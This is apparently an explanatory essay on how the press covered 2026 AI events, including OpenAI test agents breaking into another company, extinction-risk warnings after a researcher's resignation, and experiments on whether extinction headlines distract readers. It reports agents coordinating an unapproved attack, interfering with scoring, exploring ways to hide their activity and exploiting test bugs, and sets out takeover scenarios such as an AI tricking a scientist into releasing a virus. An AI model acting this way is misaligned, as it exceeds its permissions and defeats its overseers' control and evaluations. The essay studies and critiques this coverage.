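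The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the human comparison furthest in a widely shared post about the "rise and fall of agent civilizations". He wrote that agents felt frustration, formed a conspiracy and sacrificed themselves for the group, and he compared one of them to Alexander the Great. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, points out that neither of the two reports Patel was explaining mentions civilisations. Patel relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, where one agent wrote "gut says… sacrifice". Olson says there is no evidence that the agent felt anything or understood death. A reporter can stay within the evidence by saying that the agent *wrote* "sacrifice".

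There is still a case for human metaphors. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), an essay on how people describe AI, argues that we use metaphor to understand things we can't see or touch, as when we speak of spending time, and that every metaphor highlights some features and hides others. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* calls Patel's post "superb" as an explanation because it made a very complicated event understandable to ordinary readers, but criticises it for misleading them about what drove the agents. Human comparisons can also help with prediction. An engineer who expects an agent to look for a way round an obstacle, as a determined burglar would, is likely to build better barriers than one who expects the program to stop at the first error message.

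The proposed replacements have problems too. Mint says that the agents were "merely optimizing their cumulative token budget", tokens being the pieces of text that a model processes. That is also a claim about what drove them, and OpenAI's investigation instead attributed their behaviour to reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, as the boat in *CoastRunners* did), together with extreme persistence and unauthorised communication. Many Minds (2026), a podcast that interviewed Mitchell about metaphors, notes that critics favour a metaphor of their own, "autocomplete on steroids". That phrase leads readers to expect too little from a program that can break into a company, just as "rogue" leads them to expect a villain.

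"Rogue" does convey one important fact. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) uses the phrase because the agents reached another company's networks "without the knowledge or approval of any human". It immediately adds that they did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers, which makes the phrase much less misleading. But a headline has no room for that explanation, so an editor would do better to write "OpenAI's test agents broke into another company", which also names who was responsible.

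The body of a news report needed one more sentence: "OpenAI had switched off safeguards and given the agents hacking tasks, and they then attacked a company outside the test without anyone's approval." This includes the test conditions, which critics of the metaphor would want reported, and the unapproved attack, which would matter to people worried about losing control. Writers can also keep a familiar word by defining it. METR's report on Sol defines "cheating" by what the model did, such as exploiting bugs in the test, so readers aren't left to imagine that the model felt guilty.

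### Dismissals that didn't last

Rao describes two opposite readings of the break-in. In one, the agents had begun a machine civilisation. In the other, OpenAI had suffered an ordinary security failure, with poorly isolated software and exposed passwords. Some of those who took the second view in July did so before anyone had published a full investigation.

In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, Bode quoted a security analysis that found the agents clumsy. They repeated completed steps, produced streams of nonsense and hid their activity poorly. He concluded that the episode was interesting but "definitely not HAL 9000", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He also quoted Oli Buckley of Loughborough University, who said that the models had pursued an objective people gave them and hadn't developed an agenda of their own. Platformer, a technology newsletter, took the opposite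 side that month in a column on "AI denialism".

In August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their findings from the agents' records. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents had used their contact with each other to divide up the work and share discoveries. Some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others explored ways to hide what they were doing. Buckley's point still held, because the agents were trying to satisfy an evaluation that people had set them. Bode's picture of bumbling software was less convincing, because hundreds of clumsy agents can do a lot of damage if they share what works.

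In July, a journalist could fairly have written, "The agents were often clumsy and were pursuing a goal that people gave them, but investigators haven't yet reported how they worked together." Haggstrom argues in *Going rogue* that the incident was the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching catastrophic abilities. The August findings don't prove this, but they make it harder to dismiss.

ARC-AGI-3 is a clearer case because its designers had written that they expected even an AI that could solve the games to need many more moves than a person. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by any leading model was about half of one per cent, according to ARC Prize's paper. Six months later Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had based its human figure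 on about 500 members of the public, whom it had not chosen for their skill at puzzles.

In March 2026 the best model solved almost none of the games, which ordinary people can manage. A reporter who gave that result without its date, as a permanent limit on AI, would have misled readers, because the claim that "AI can't learn new games" was false by September. ARC Prize also reported openly that its own expectation had failed, which few forecasters or columnists do.

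Dismissive headlines can drop conditions just as inflated ones do. The Los Angeles Times column says that AI is not poised to wipe out humanity, and cites researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. They thought that extinction would require human action and that anyone attempting it would face great obstacles, but they also wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out". The column includes this caveat, but its headline omits it. The column also says that the AI systems involved in the hacking were still under their handlers' control. That is very hard to reconcile with an attack that none of them knew about or approved, although they could and should have prevented it.

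Reporters can guard against this error by giving the date of every claim that an AI system can't do something, and by treating dismissals and alarms with equal caution when they come before the investigation.

### Why conditions go missing

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher, told Straight Arrow in June 2026 that AI coverage follows a hype cycle, in which a new technology first raises wild expectations. Coverage then splits into utopian and dystopian accounts, and after some months more careful reporting appears and the excitement cools.

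This fits the years after ChatGPT fairly well, but careful accounts appeared faster in the 2026 cases. The careful version of the Astra score was out on launch day, METR's doubts were in its original report, and the challenge to Anthropic's discovery took four days to appear. People who read only the careful stories would have been well informed almost at once, but the less careful versions kept circulating too.

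Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, puts most of the blame on speed. Companies release new products so often that newsrooms can't examine each one, and a report even a day late is worth less to them. She says technology platforms add to the pressure by influencing which articles people see and leaving news organisations with little money for deeper work. Under those conditions, an announcement has the advantage of being cheap to cover. Anthropic's discovery had another advantage, since Amodei mentioned it to the United Nations Security Council on the day of the announcement.

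Porto thinks coverage lacks follow-up. Reporters seldom return to ask whether the product worked, whether people used it or what it cost them. The exceptions in 2026 were valuable. *Fortune* went back to the launch page after most people had stopped looking, *The New York Times* found the Copenhagen biologist, and The Next Web corrected its own coverage. An editor could make this routine by scheduling a check, perhaps a month after every major launch, to see which claims had held up.

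Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* describes a "swarming effect" among journalists. When everyone they follow online is discussing a story, it feels as if the whole world is, so they write about it too. That would help explain how a phrase like "gone rogue" got into so many reports in a few days. Ahmed (2026), an editor at *Fortune*, warned in August that metaphors chosen to help readers may add to the problem.

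Warzel advises concentrating on what is possible now and not on hypotheticals. This would have improved the Astra coverage, and it suits reporting on consumer products. It suits AI safety less well, because the field is partly about preventing harms that haven't happened yet. A reporter who ignored every hypothetical could not have written about an AI agent breaking into a company until July 2026. Forecasts deserve coverage if the reporter explains what they depend on, whether they predict sales or a "more than 10 per cent" chance of extinction.

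### Advice for reporters, mostly untested

The Associated Press (AP) publishes a style guide that many newsrooms follow. When the AP first added advice on AI, it told journalists not to attribute human characteristics or gendered pronouns to these systems, and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). In the May 2026 edition, it added an entry for "AI agent" in which it asks writers to explain what the technology is being used for (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*).

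In September AP warned journalists again, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026). It said that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and that reporters should explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. The advice on what to explain is the better part. A reporter who followed it in July would have named OpenAI, described the break-in and asked how well the agents had performed. But AP also treats as settled several questions that researchers still argue about, and reporters can say what a machine did without deciding whether it can "want" anything.

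Even critics of human metaphors find them hard to avoid. Anika Collier Navaroli, who wrote the Columbia Journalism Review column, compares the OpenAI agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password to play a game. The child had "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation". Navaroli succeeds in showing how silly it would be to call the child superintelligent, but she also explains a machine by giving it a child's motivation.

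It is unclear whether any of this advice works. None of these guides comes with a trial showing that reporters who use it make fewer mistakes, or that their readers end up with more accurate beliefs. The available evidence isn't encouraging. AP already advised against describing AI in human terms when it joked, in its July story about the break-in, that James Cameron, director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us".

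Researchers could test the advice fairly easily. They could give one group of readers the Astra story with "99.9 per cent" alone and another group the version with the added sentence, then ask both groups how the model compares with its predecessor. They could also compare articles from before and after September 2026 to see whether newsrooms that follow AP's style changed their wording. The experiment would be more useful, because a newsroom could stop writing "rogue" and still give readers the wrong idea of what happened.

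## What did the press do with the extinction warnings of September 2026?

Late on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that his argument was narrower than most summaries of it. He said that the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure it was under, not that it was fake, and that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

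Another sentence spread much more widely. Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

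By the next evening, when PBS News Hour led with the story, Coxon's post had more than 70 million views. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect quotes that exchange as a sign of how credulous the coverage was. But *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Hinton qualified this, apparently in the same interview, by saying that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

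Coxon then gave several interviews, which International Business Times collects in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models aren't intelligent enough to outwit people on that scale. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He told *WIRED* that his colleagues at Anthropic used the words "endgame" and "crunch time" for the next year or two.

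On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says he asked for slower development and for outsiders to help evaluate models. The Indian news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), reported that Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

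Politicians had responded even sooner. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on legislation and invited fellow senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. The radio station Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former British minister, had cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty.

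### Why an old claim became front-page news

Insiders had been giving such warnings for years. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, reported that Paul Christiano saw a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that left many or most humans dead. NDTV reported that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at Oxford that the technology still had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet".

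Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts Coxon's post as at least the fifth prominent resignation or mass statement of its kind since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", posted when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at the leading AI companies called on the American government, in an open letter, to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic were among those who signed. The signatories were far more senior as a group than Coxon, but their letter gave television producers no central character and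 no predicted date for human extinction.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was ready to listen, because people who already resented the AI industry had a reason to believe the worst of it. In 2023 data centres weren't yet a political issue. By September 2026 polls showed that most Americans opposed having one nearby, and local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year.

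This can't be the whole story, since Sharma's post appeared just as opinion was turning and got little attention by comparison. The break-in at Hugging Face came between the two resignations, so after July reporters could connect Coxon's warning to something that had happened. Coxon did so himself when he called such attacks "warning shots". His wording was also much blunter than Sharma's, and Sharma had no endorsement like the one Hubinger gave Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger, who headed a safety team and still worked at Anthropic, had endorsed it, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. With only one case, we can't tell how much each of these differences mattered.

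Chance may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he writes of over 100 million accounts "telling us" that opinion has shifted. One person can produce several views on X, and the total includes views from people who rejected Coxon's warning.

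### Reporting "more than 10 per cent"

NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* noted that the number was Hubinger's own estimate and not Anthropic's. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also attributed it correctly. *Shut It Down*, from the South African site Briefly, called Hubinger a *former* employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon. This error changes the story, because a man who still runs the team has more to lose by speaking than a former employee would, and more need to explain why he stays.

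The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings into a claim that neither had made. It told readers there was a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030. Coxon had said "by the end of the decade" without giving a probability, and Hubinger's probability was for "the next decade", which runs to 2036.

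Some arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that the risk is the same every year, and call it *r*. The chance of getting through ten years is then (1 − *r*)^10. If the ten-year risk is 10 per cent, that chance is 0.9, and so

*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1 per cent a year. At that rate the risk up to the 2030 World Cup is roughly 4 per cent, well under half of what the newspaper printed.

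"One per cent a year" helps readers to grasp the size of Hubinger's claim, but he doesn't think the risk is constant. He called the danger from present models low and said he was worried about AI that improves itself. If there were no risk for the first five years, each of the next five would need a risk of about 2.1 per cent to produce the same total. He also wrote "more than" 10 per cent, so a reporter who writes "a 10 per cent chance" makes his estimate sound lower and more exact than it was.

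Other people's estimates are often for other events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that P(doom), the insiders' shorthand for "probability of doom", means literal extinction to some and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society to others. EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* lists surveys alongside individual guesses. Some of the figures in circulation that month were these:

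| Who | Event | Period | Estimate | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Stanciuc |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Existential catastrophe | None given | 99.99% | Axios |
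| 2,778 AI researchers (median) | Extinction or similarly severe outcome | 100 years | 5% | EA Crux Project |
| Superforecasters, people with good records of prediction | AI-caused extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | The Irish Times |
| AI forecasting systems | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Under 5% | Harford |

The gap between Hubinger and the superforecasters is larger than it looks, because their estimates cover very different periods. Spread over the rest of the century, 0.38 per cent comes to about one chance in 20,000 a year. Hubinger's figure is about 200 times that. The superforecasters' estimate is several years old, and some of them may have changed their minds. One person's estimate can change a lot in a year. The blogger Liam Robins put his P(doom) at 3.38 per cent in 2025 and raised it fivefold a year later in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). The two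 decimal places come from his arithmetic and don't indicate how accurate the estimate is.

MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian site that seems to have reprinted the BBC's report, told its readers that Hubinger didn't say how AI would wipe people out. A newspaper could have covered nearly all of this in two sentences: "Hubinger personally guesses there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036, with most of the danger coming from systems that don't exist yet. That number doesn't come from a tested method, and experienced forecasters have given figures far below 1 per cent for the whole century."

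### Prophecies with decimal points

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at RAND, would go further and stop calling such numbers forecasts. In remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he calls them "better understood as prophecies", because every one depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He had already tried another approach, which he described in Scientific American in 2025. He and two others, an engineer and a mathematician, put aside their scepticism and worked out in detail how AI might cause human extinction, looking at nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. Unlike a percentage, a study like that gives governments something to guard, such as a laboratory that makes DNA to order.

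As the September figures spread, Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, republished *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* in Normal Tech. The essay argues that people trust a number because numbers usually come from an established method, and that no such method exists for estimating AI existential risk. They ask readers to imagine that the two of them had announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years. Anyone would demand to see the evidence before acting, and they argue that governments owe citizens the same justification before restricting what people may do.

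Hinton more or less agrees. He told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", but he still gives his own estimate.

There are decent reasons for putting numbers on the risk. Hubinger and a superforecaster could both sign the sentence "AI could kill us all", although one is about 200 times more worried than the other. Their estimates show a disagreement that the word "could" hides. Harford recalls that when the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied expert predictions, he found many too vague for anyone to hold the expert to them. Tetlock's remedy was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Waiting isn't much use for testing forecasts of human extinction, but Tetlock is now involved in a project that uses AI systems to forecast smaller disasters as well, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. If those happen more or less often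 than forecast, people will learn something about the larger risks.

The public can also judge from a number how much risk the speaker is prepared to accept. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is unfair in one way, since an engineer's figure would rest on records of past flights and Hubinger has no comparable record for superintelligence. Inside an AI company, Axios says, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But it is fair to ask why someone who believes the figure continues the work, and nobody could have pressed Hubinger on this as hard if he had written "some risk".

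Reporters should print Hubinger's number as evidence of what he believes. They shouldn't do calculations with it the way newspapers do with inflation forecasts, and any headline that includes it should name him.

### How fair were the critics?

The harshest attack on the coverage came from the technology writer Karl Bode, who wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. He thinks this helped the industry oversell its products and escape blame for its decisions, and that it drew attention away from corruption and other harms. He writes that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for "all of four months" and offered no evidence.

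The charge about awareness doesn't fit the major reports. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by attributing the concerns to Coxon and describes the danger that the technology might "elude human control". The BBC text on MyJoyOnline gives Hubinger's view that current models pose little risk in its second sentence. An Axios explainer says, in a paragraph headed "Reality check", that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The explainer also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Neither of Axios' two long pieces claims that software has become conscious, and Coxon's posts didn't depend on that claim either.

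Bode is right about the four months, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* confirms them. But he leaves out Coxon's time at OpenAI, which made up most of the three years. He has a stronger case when he says that *The New York Times* presented Coxon to listeners as a whistleblower in a "rebellion" that would "change everything". Whistleblowers normally disclose something hidden, but Coxon mostly gave opinions. Mint reports him saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared that it would have to as the race became tighter. That remark deserved far more attention than it got, because readers who saw only "neither company is acting responsibly" would probably have guessed that he had witnessed misconduct.

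A careful editor could have caught some smaller faults. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote of the companies' pursuit of "a technology that poses existential risks to humanity", and readers can't tell whether this is Coxon's opinion or the newspaper's. Adding "he says" would have fixed it. The Axios explainer says that nobody can know the odds of extinction, but it begins with researchers who "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance, as if that were an established fact, and ends with scientists warning that "the chances are real".

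Several critics suspected the warnings were a sales pitch. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that the computer scientist Wendy Hall had told the BBC some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". The Los Angeles Times column calls this "doom-bragging" and applies the term to Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which reportedly warned of "existential risks to humanity". The column also offers another explanation, that a company whose chief executive has talked about the danger for years would look odd if it left the danger out. This seems more likely, because prospectuses normally list risks.

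Coxon himself had little to gain from promoting Anthropic, since he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* adds that the warnings led politicians to call for pauses just when the companies needed growth to justify their valuations, so "if it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure". It also points out that people who speak out can market themselves by doing so, and may get podcast appearances and a book deal.

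Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, was more careful than either camp. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but gives a "disconcerting (and plausible)" first-hand account of how people inside two leading companies think. The article compares the employees' exchange of percentages to a late-night dormitory conversation, and notes that few of them know much about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come, such as biology.

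Marcus's distinction is also the best defence of the coverage. Reporters had Hubinger's account of his own team's work as well as Coxon's account of his colleagues' fears. Most headlines used Hubinger's percentage, but his admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence was a better story, because he was in a position to know it, other staff could confirm or deny it, and a reporter could ask the company for a reply.

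The summer's incidents supported the part of the warning about agents acting without anyone's approval, but they didn't show that agents want to harm people or could survive a determined effort to switch them off. A report that mentioned extinction alongside the attack on Hugging Face needed to explain how far one is from the other, and Newport makes a useful start. He explains that the systems Hubinger fears are essentially ordinary programs that repeatedly send a language model a description of a goal and the current situation. He thinks this makes the talk of doom look deranged. His explanation does make the agents less mysterious, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were programs of this kind.

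Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what anyone should do. This was no longer quite true by the end of Coxon's interviews, since he had called for coordination between companies and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Few of the first reports included these proposals.

### Asking how it would happen

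Some journalists asked how extinction would happen. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* asked how software would physically kill 8.3 billion people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answered that scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system might trick a scientist into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares suggested that an AI with an automated laboratory might not need a person's help.

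The reporter then took those answers to people who doubted them. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. He said that the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and that drug design would be easy if designing such things on a computer were enough. Heidy Khlaaf objected that the claim is unscientific because it isn't open to disproof.

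Readers of that article could see where the two sides disagree. Larsen and Soares assume that enough intelligence can replace most of the trial and error in a laboratory, and Xing thinks it can't. That question is as much about biology as about computers, and researchers can collect evidence on it, for example by measuring how much AI shortens the search for a new drug. This made the article more useful to readers than reports that quoted the percentage and then somebody calling it absurd.

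WNYC's public radio programme *On the Media* examined the argument itself. In its 18 September episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, Brooke Gladstone spent about 20 minutes with Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker*, who had written the article "Can A.I. 'Go Rogue'?". They discussed two competing stories about AI, one that maximises its power and one that minimises it, and how people who believe either can misunderstand both the technology and what to do about it. A daily news report seldom has room for this, but Bloomberg's article managed a short version. Its best answer to whether AI will kill everyone was that nobody knows, and its second best was "probably not", with odds that remain worryingly high.

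By October news reports were giving way to arguments between well-known writers. Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that in-person debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and published an open letter with four arguments against the doomers. Alexander replied with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, much of which was about whether Pinker had behaved honourably.

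Pinker's first argument returns to Xing's point. He says that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that even the cleverest mind can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually surpass people. Alexander makes a good case that progress will continue, and he says that Pinker has doubted it at every stage since 2019. But a machine cleverer than any biologist could still be limited by the pace of its experiments, such as the time cultures take to grow.

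## Does coverage change what the public believes?

Many critics of September's extinction stories objected to the stories' effect as much as to their accuracy. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Jack Stilgoe as saying that people who build regulation around an imagined future "lose sight of where the real power lies". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address" the harms people already know about. The Los Angeles Times column that dismissed the warnings names environmental damage from data centres and job losses as two such harms.

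In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study that predates ChatGPT, experts called stories about superintelligence important but feared that they distract from more pressing problems. One said that books such as Bostrom's make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. A year later, an editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* is a response to that editorial.

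The claim could be about several groups. A newspaper reader might stop worrying about biased hiring software after a week of stories about extinction. An editor might send the paper's only AI reporter to cover a resignation instead of a data centre, and a legislator might spend a year on superintelligence and never get to privacy. Lennard is thinking mostly of executives and governments. She finds it suspicious that the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. A simpler explanation for the timing is that they spoke within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, when the subject was already leading the news.

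The best evidence so far is about readers.

### Three experiments with headlines

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part more than once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

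Each participant was in one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. A second read five about AI's present harms to society, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were.

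Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. They realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

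The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, they would also lower people's ratings of those harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
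|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

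Six of the seven differences are increases, though only the one from February is statistically reliable. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other concerns. If anything, the headlines made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

The exception was in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as distraction would predict. The result only just missed the usual threshold for significance, but it didn't recur in June. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way for the June result, which makes it compatible with a drop of nearly 0.2 points but not with one as large as May's. Half of the May sample was British, and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, while in June they rated all of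 them. Either difference might explain the gap, or the May result may have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, but the phrase "do not distract" in their title is too strong.

In June, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange, since it is hard to think of a larger impact than the end of humanity. People may have used the top of the scale for anything that sounded serious, or rated roughly how much each harm bothered them. Either way, a small shift in these ratings is hard to interpret.

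Hoes words the conclusion more carefully in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. She says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### What five headlines can't show

The experiments measured the effect of five headlines on people who had just read them. In September 2026 people heard about the same subject every day for weeks, from politicians and friends as well as newspapers. Repetition might produce a much larger effect, or people might get tired of the subject.

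Ratings are also a lenient test, because a survey respondent can give every danger eight out of ten, while a legislator with limited time has to choose among them. In their earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the dangers, which is closer to what the critics mean, but the article's main results are all ratings.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leave open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the agendas of institutions. This seems right, because Stilgoe and Lennard's claim about parliaments could be true even if every number in the table is correct.

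Researchers could test that part of the claim without surveying the public. They could count a newspaper's stories about data centres, wrongful arrests and biased software in the months before and after Coxon's resignation. They would need the number of stories as well as the share. If a newspaper ran 20 stories about present harms each month and then added 40 about extinction, the share about present harms would fall sharply even though readers got as many of those stories as before. Researchers could also count bills, hearings and research grants that address present harms. Falling numbers would support the critics. But the numbers might also rise, because a politician frightened about extinction may vote for independent safety testing, which could catch ordinary failures too.

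Some evidence suggests that the public was still concerned about present harms after September. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate sources of hostility to AI. That is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits what Hoes and Gilardi found.

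### Experts who read the arguments

Hoes and Gilardi studied ordinary adults, who may have thought little about AI risk before. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students who work on AI. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", read a short passage (longer than the texts Hoes and Gilardi used), and then rated the statements again.

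Each person received one of four passages, assigned at random. The first, by Stuart Russell, summarises the fears about alignment. The second was from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an influential warning mostly about technologies other than AI. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, describes a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, used for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that mentions neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence.

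Participants' opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small for Field to rule out chance. They reacted to Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario much as they did to the *WIRED* article, and they found Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant complained that the reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

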